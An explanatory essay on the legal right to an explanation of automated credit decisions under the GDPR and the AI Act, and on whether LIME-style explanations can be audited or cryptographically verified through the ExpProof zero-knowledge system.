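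The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must show which personal data the system used. A company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and the complexity of its system does not excuse it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

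A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

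The judgment gives CK less help in checking what the agency tells her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could test whether they were consistent. The Vienna court asked whether the GDPR requires an explanation that its recipient can verify. The Court of Justice answered that the explanation must describe what the company actually did, but did not require that the recipient be able to confirm this.

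Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also creates a right to an explanation, covering most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that loan applicants must therefore rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead. Article 18(8) of that directive entitles them to a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and risks.

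The date from which Article 86 applies is disputable. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, ties the new dates to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, Article 86 kept its original date of 2 August 2026. A company could still argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Section 1 of Chapter III apply.

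### Whether a local surrogate would be enough

A LIME explanation would meet part of these duties because it is short and names some of the data that affected the score. But it describes a surrogate the bank fitted afterwards, while the Court asked for the procedure the company applied. A list of five features may also omit personal data that the model used.

The approximation is a particular problem for the kind of explanation the Court suggested. In the earlier loan example, the surrogate gave the applicant a score of 0.56 at a lower income, but the model gave her 0.5. If the bank lent to anyone who scored at least 0.55, the surrogate would wrongly imply that she would still have got the loan.

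Górski objects more broadly to technical explanations, including LIME's. He cites studies in which lawyers and other prospective users did not know how to interpret passages that an explanation method had highlighted. He points out that nobody expects a judge to report how their neurons fired, and he thinks a bank should give a justification, which sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions and connects them by argument.

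A justification of this kind would be much easier to contest than a list of weights. But a bank could write a convincing one for a decision its model reached on different grounds, and an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what the model responded to. The Court's phrase "actually applied" also suggests that a plausible justification is not enough.

### Opposed interests

Engineers who explain their own model to fix it want the explanation to be right. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this a cooperative context. In an adversarial context, the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. The paper's main example is a refused loan. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank in court, so the bank has an incentive to make its decision look incontestable and little incentive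 to reveal a fault.

The bank can also act on that incentive. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions are highly ambiguous, so an owner can choose among many without the recipient noticing. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) that earlier research has shown owners can supply misleading explanations, and that a recipient who sees only one explanation cannot expose this. CK had grounds for suspicion because her excellent score contradicted the refusal, but a false explanation that agreed with the decision would have given her none.

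Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations cannot serve their legal purpose in adversarial contexts. At best, testing can show that an explanation is consistent with the decisions, and they think that anyone able to run such tests would usually do better to test the decisions directly. They say that a society unwilling to trust an owner with any discretion should forbid black boxes for that use and favour models that people can read, which is close to Rudin's position on COMPAS.

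Their argument applies fully when the bank alone decides which model to explain, which method to use and which result to release. It would be weaker if the bank had to fix those choices in advance and someone else could confirm that it had kept to them. A bank's interests are also not always opposed to its customers', since it profits when a refused applicant learns how to qualify and comes back.

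### Checking explanations by pooling them

A charity could collect the decisions and explanations that many applicants received, then check whether each explanation correctly predicted the decisions on similar applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculated how many cases such an auditor would need.

They treat an explanation as a region, R, together with a simple rule, g, that should match the hidden model, f, inside the region. For example, the region might contain everyone aged 30 to 35 who earns between £20,000 and £25,000, and the rule might predict refusal for all of them. Two quantities describe the explanation:

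local loss = share of the people in R for whom g and f disagree

local mass = share of the whole population that is in R

The auditor sets a threshold, γ, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. This requires data on other people who fall inside the explanations' regions, so the amount of data needed depends on the smallest local mass, λ, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the locality.

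Suppose every region contains one in every 1,000 applicants. Among 20,000 pooled cases, about 20 will fall inside any one region, and the auditor can roughly estimate how often the rule fails there. If every region contains only one in a million applicants, about 98 per cent of the explanations will have no other applicant to test them on. Finding about 20 applicants for each explanation would take 20 million cases.

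An auditor might hope to manage with less by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this does not work in general. For any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations on which the method's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also describe a method that does succeed, with a number of cases that, apart from constants and logarithms, is at most:

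1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

Here ε₂ is the permitted error in the final estimate and ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold. If each region contains one person in 1,000, the threshold is 0.1 and the relative error is 10 per cent, the second term alone is 10 million. That many cases would guarantee success, though fewer may be enough in practice.

Regions can be extremely small when the model uses many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that combines a ball-shaped region with a linear rule has either a local loss of at least one-sixth or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit on local mass is about one person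 in 1.2 billion.

Both negative results rely on cases chosen to be hard, and real credit data may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors, the if-then rules of Ribeiro and colleagues, can be audited on tables with few features, so their remark that groups of users are "never" in a position to audit explanations is too strong. They also assume that the auditor receives a random sample of cases and cannot send queries. An examiner with black-box access could query the model with as many variants of one application as the bank allowed. Refused applicants seldom have that access, so the result is discouraging for them. Even a successful audit would show only that the rules match the decisions, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider necessary but not sufficient for trust.

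### How ExpProof works

In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) place the burden of proof on the bank. They think it is unreasonable to expect individual customers to collect enough explanations for a consistency check.

The system uses two standard cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a short string that doesn't reveal the weights but prevents the bank from substituting different ones later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about a secret is true while revealing nothing else about the secret. The bank can always produce a valid proof of a true statement, but it has only a negligible chance of producing one for a false statement.

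ExpProof combines these tools with LIME in six steps:

1. Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to a random number. The model's architecture is public. The bank also publishes or commits to the settings for LIME.
2. The applicant sends her details and a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two random numbers to make a key, and uses the key to generate perturbed samples around her application. The main experiments used 300.
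4. It runs the model on the application and on every sample. The proof confirms that the committed weights produced all these answers, but the applicant sees only the answer to her own application.
5. It fits a linear surrogate with the Lasso. The proof confirms that the fit is close to the best possible one.
6. It sends her the decision, the largest weights (five in the experiments) and the proof. Her software checks the proof against the published commitments.

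The two random numbers prevent either side from choosing the samples. Suppose that each number is a single digit and the key is the last digit of their sum. The bank commits to 7 and the applicant then sends 6, so the key is 3. Each chose a digit without knowing the other's, so neither could aim for a particular key. Real keys are far too large to guess. Poseidon, a hash function that suits zero-knowledge proofs, then turns the key into a long sequence of random-looking numbers, from which the bank must build the samples. The key permits only one set of samples, so the bank cannot repeat the procedure and release the most convenient list.

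Finding the best Lasso weights inside a zero-knowledge proof would be slow, so the bank finds them outside it and proves only that they are good enough. Let n be the number of samples, y the model's outputs, X the table of sample values and α the strength of the Lasso's penalty. If every sample counts equally and the surrogate has no constant, the Lasso looks for the weights w that minimise:

P(w) = ‖y − Xw‖² / 2n + α × Σ |w(j)|

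Every problem of this form has a companion, called its dual:

D(v) = v · y − n × ‖v‖² / 2

The list v may contain any numbers that keep every entry of Xᵀv between −α and α. For every such list, D(v) is at most the minimum of P. The difference P(w) − D(v) is the duality gap. If the gap is 0.01, P(w) is at most 0.01 above the minimum, and the bank has shown this without anyone having to find the minimum again.

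A problem with one sample and one feature shows how the check works. Let the sample's value and the model's output both be 1, and let α be 0.2. The best weight is 0.8, which gives P = 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18. The best permitted v is 0.2, which gives D = 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18, so the gap is zero. Now suppose that the public settings allow a gap of 0.01:

| Weight the bank submits | P(w) | D(0.2) | Gap | Result |
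|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 | Accepted |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.001 | Accepted |
| 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.180 | 0.180 | Rejected |

The bank supplies both v and w, but it cannot cheat through its choice of v, because no permitted v makes D higher than 0.18 and a poor choice can only widen the gap. The proof software works with whole numbers, so the bank must round its weights, and the check has to tolerate a small gap even when the bank is honest.

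### Versions of LIME that are cheaper to prove

Every operation takes much more computation in a zero-knowledge proof, so Yadav and colleagues looked for versions of LIME with fewer demanding steps. They tried drawing samples from a bell curve centred on the application and drawing them evenly from a box around it. They combined each method with either the usual exponential kernel or no kernel, which means every sample counts equally. Zero-knowledge software cannot easily calculate an exponential, so the versions with a kernel look up its values in a table and prove that they match.

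Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets, covering census incomes (14 features), credit card defaults (23) and German loans (20). They measured fidelity by drawing 1,000 points near an application and counting how often the surrogate and the model put a point in the same class. They averaged the results over 50 applications.

For neural networks, the four versions were about equally faithful. Sampling from a bell curve did slightly better on the credit card data, which had the most features. It took more computation to prove than sampling evenly, because the bank first generates evenly spread numbers and then converts them. Leaving out the kernel saved time without an obvious loss of fidelity, so Yadav and colleagues favour bell-curve sampling with no kernel. They suspect that the neighbourhoods were too small for the kernel to matter, so the result may not hold for wider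 ones.

On this measure, too, a surrogate that refuses everybody can score perfectly, if the model refuses everyone near the applicant.

BorderLIME addresses that problem by adapting Laugel and colleagues' proposal to explain the nearest point on the decision boundary. Their search examines successive rings of random points around the input, and proving all the model's answers would take too long. BorderLIME instead picks a few random directions and moves along each in fixed-length steps until the model's answer changes. It then runs LIME at the closest point where the answer changed. The searches are independent, so a bank could run them in parallel.

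A long step may jump over a narrow area where the answer differs. In theory, the right step length is the stability radius, the largest distance within which no realistic input's answer changes. Yadav and colleagues approximated it by trying six lengths, from 0.01 to 0.15, and taking the smallest that led to a change of answer for all 50 test inputs. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee the correct value. The search also covers only a few directions, so it may miss a closer boundary point in another.

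With bell-curve sampling and no kernel, BorderLIME was at least as faithful as standard LIME and sometimes more so. With 5,000 samples instead of 300, it was consistently more faithful for neural networks. Sampling evenly did noticeably worse here, and on two of the datasets it needed three times as many samples to do as well. As with Laugel and colleagues' method, the explanation does not describe the applicant's own position, so the bank should say which point it explained.

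### What a proof costs

For neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took at most about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. The table gives the averages with bell-curve sampling and no kernel.

| | LIME, neural network | BorderLIME, neural network | LIME, random forest | BorderLIME, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
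| Generating the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes | 2.02 minutes | 8.46 minutes |
| Checking the proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds | 0.14 seconds | 0.44 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB | 16.2 KB | 17.3 KB |

The applicant could check a proof almost instantly, but the bank would need more computing power to generate one. Yadav and colleagues used a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, though they did not explicitly divide the work among the processors. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 refusals would take 25 hours if the server generated them one after another. A bank that explained only the refusals people asked about would need far fewer proofs.

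The models were very small. Each neural network had two layers of 16 units, with fewer than 1,000 weights in total, and each random forest had five or six trees, compared with 1,000 trees in Ribeiro and colleagues' timing test. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places for the proof software reduced their test accuracy by about 1 per cent.

Yadav and colleagues cite other systems that prove the outputs of much larger models, one from 2023 for a network with 512 layers and one from 2024 for large language models. Proving the model's output for an input is only one part of what ExpProof has to do. A LIME explanation with 300 samples requires proof of 301 outputs, so proving an explanation may be impractical even for a model where proving a single output is practical.

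### What a valid proof establishes

A valid proof shows that the committed model made the decision, that the bank ran the stated version of LIME on that same model, and that the bank did not pick the samples. If the agency in CK's case had committed to its model, it could not have proved a very good score for data that the model scored badly. The applicant also needs the exact input to check the proof, so she learns which data the bank used and can look for errors in them. This partly meets the Court's demand that an explanation show which personal data the system used.

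These guarantees depend on everyone using the same commitment. A bank that gave some customers one commitment and the rest another could treat the two groups differently and still give each customer a valid proof. The bank therefore needs to post its commitments publicly. It also has to make a new commitment each time it retrains its model, and applicants need to know which one was in force when the bank assessed them.

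The proof shows that the bank computed the surrogate correctly, not that the surrogate resembles the model. ExpProof would certify even a surrogate as poor as the linear ones on the California Housing data. The bank could in principle extend the proof to the surrogate's R², because the proof already covers all the outputs needed to calculate it. An applicant would then know how much weight to give the explanation. Similarly, committing to LIME's settings stops the bank from adjusting them for each customer, but not from choosing unhelpful settings for everybody.

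The proof also doesn't show that the model is fair. The bank can commit to a discriminatory model and then explain it by the agreed procedure. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot help if the owner has corrupted the model, and that ruling this out would require a further proof of how the owner trained it. They mention separate research on zero-knowledge proofs of training and of fairness. They present their system as one of several requirements for a trustworthy explanation, alongside faithfulness, stability and resistance to manipulation.

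The proof reveals nothing about the model's weights beyond what the decision and explanation already reveal, but a series of explanations can reveal enough for someone to copy a simple model.

The procedure that the Court of Justice laid down for trade secrets could fill some of these gaps. A supervisory authority that receives the weights needs no cryptography to measure the surrogate's fidelity or test the model for discrimination. But it must be sure that the bank handed over the model that made the decisions. A commitment provides that assurance, because the authority can check the weights against the string the bank published beforehand.

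For many applicants, a simpler proof would be more useful than ExpProof. The Court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, and existing systems can prove a model's output for a single input. The bank could run the committed model on the application with a higher income and prove the result. This requires proving one output instead of 301, and it doesn't rely on a surrogate. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with an error in his COMPAS form, needed this kind of proof. The applicant or her lawyer would still have to decide which changes to ask about, and LIME's list of weights could help them choose.
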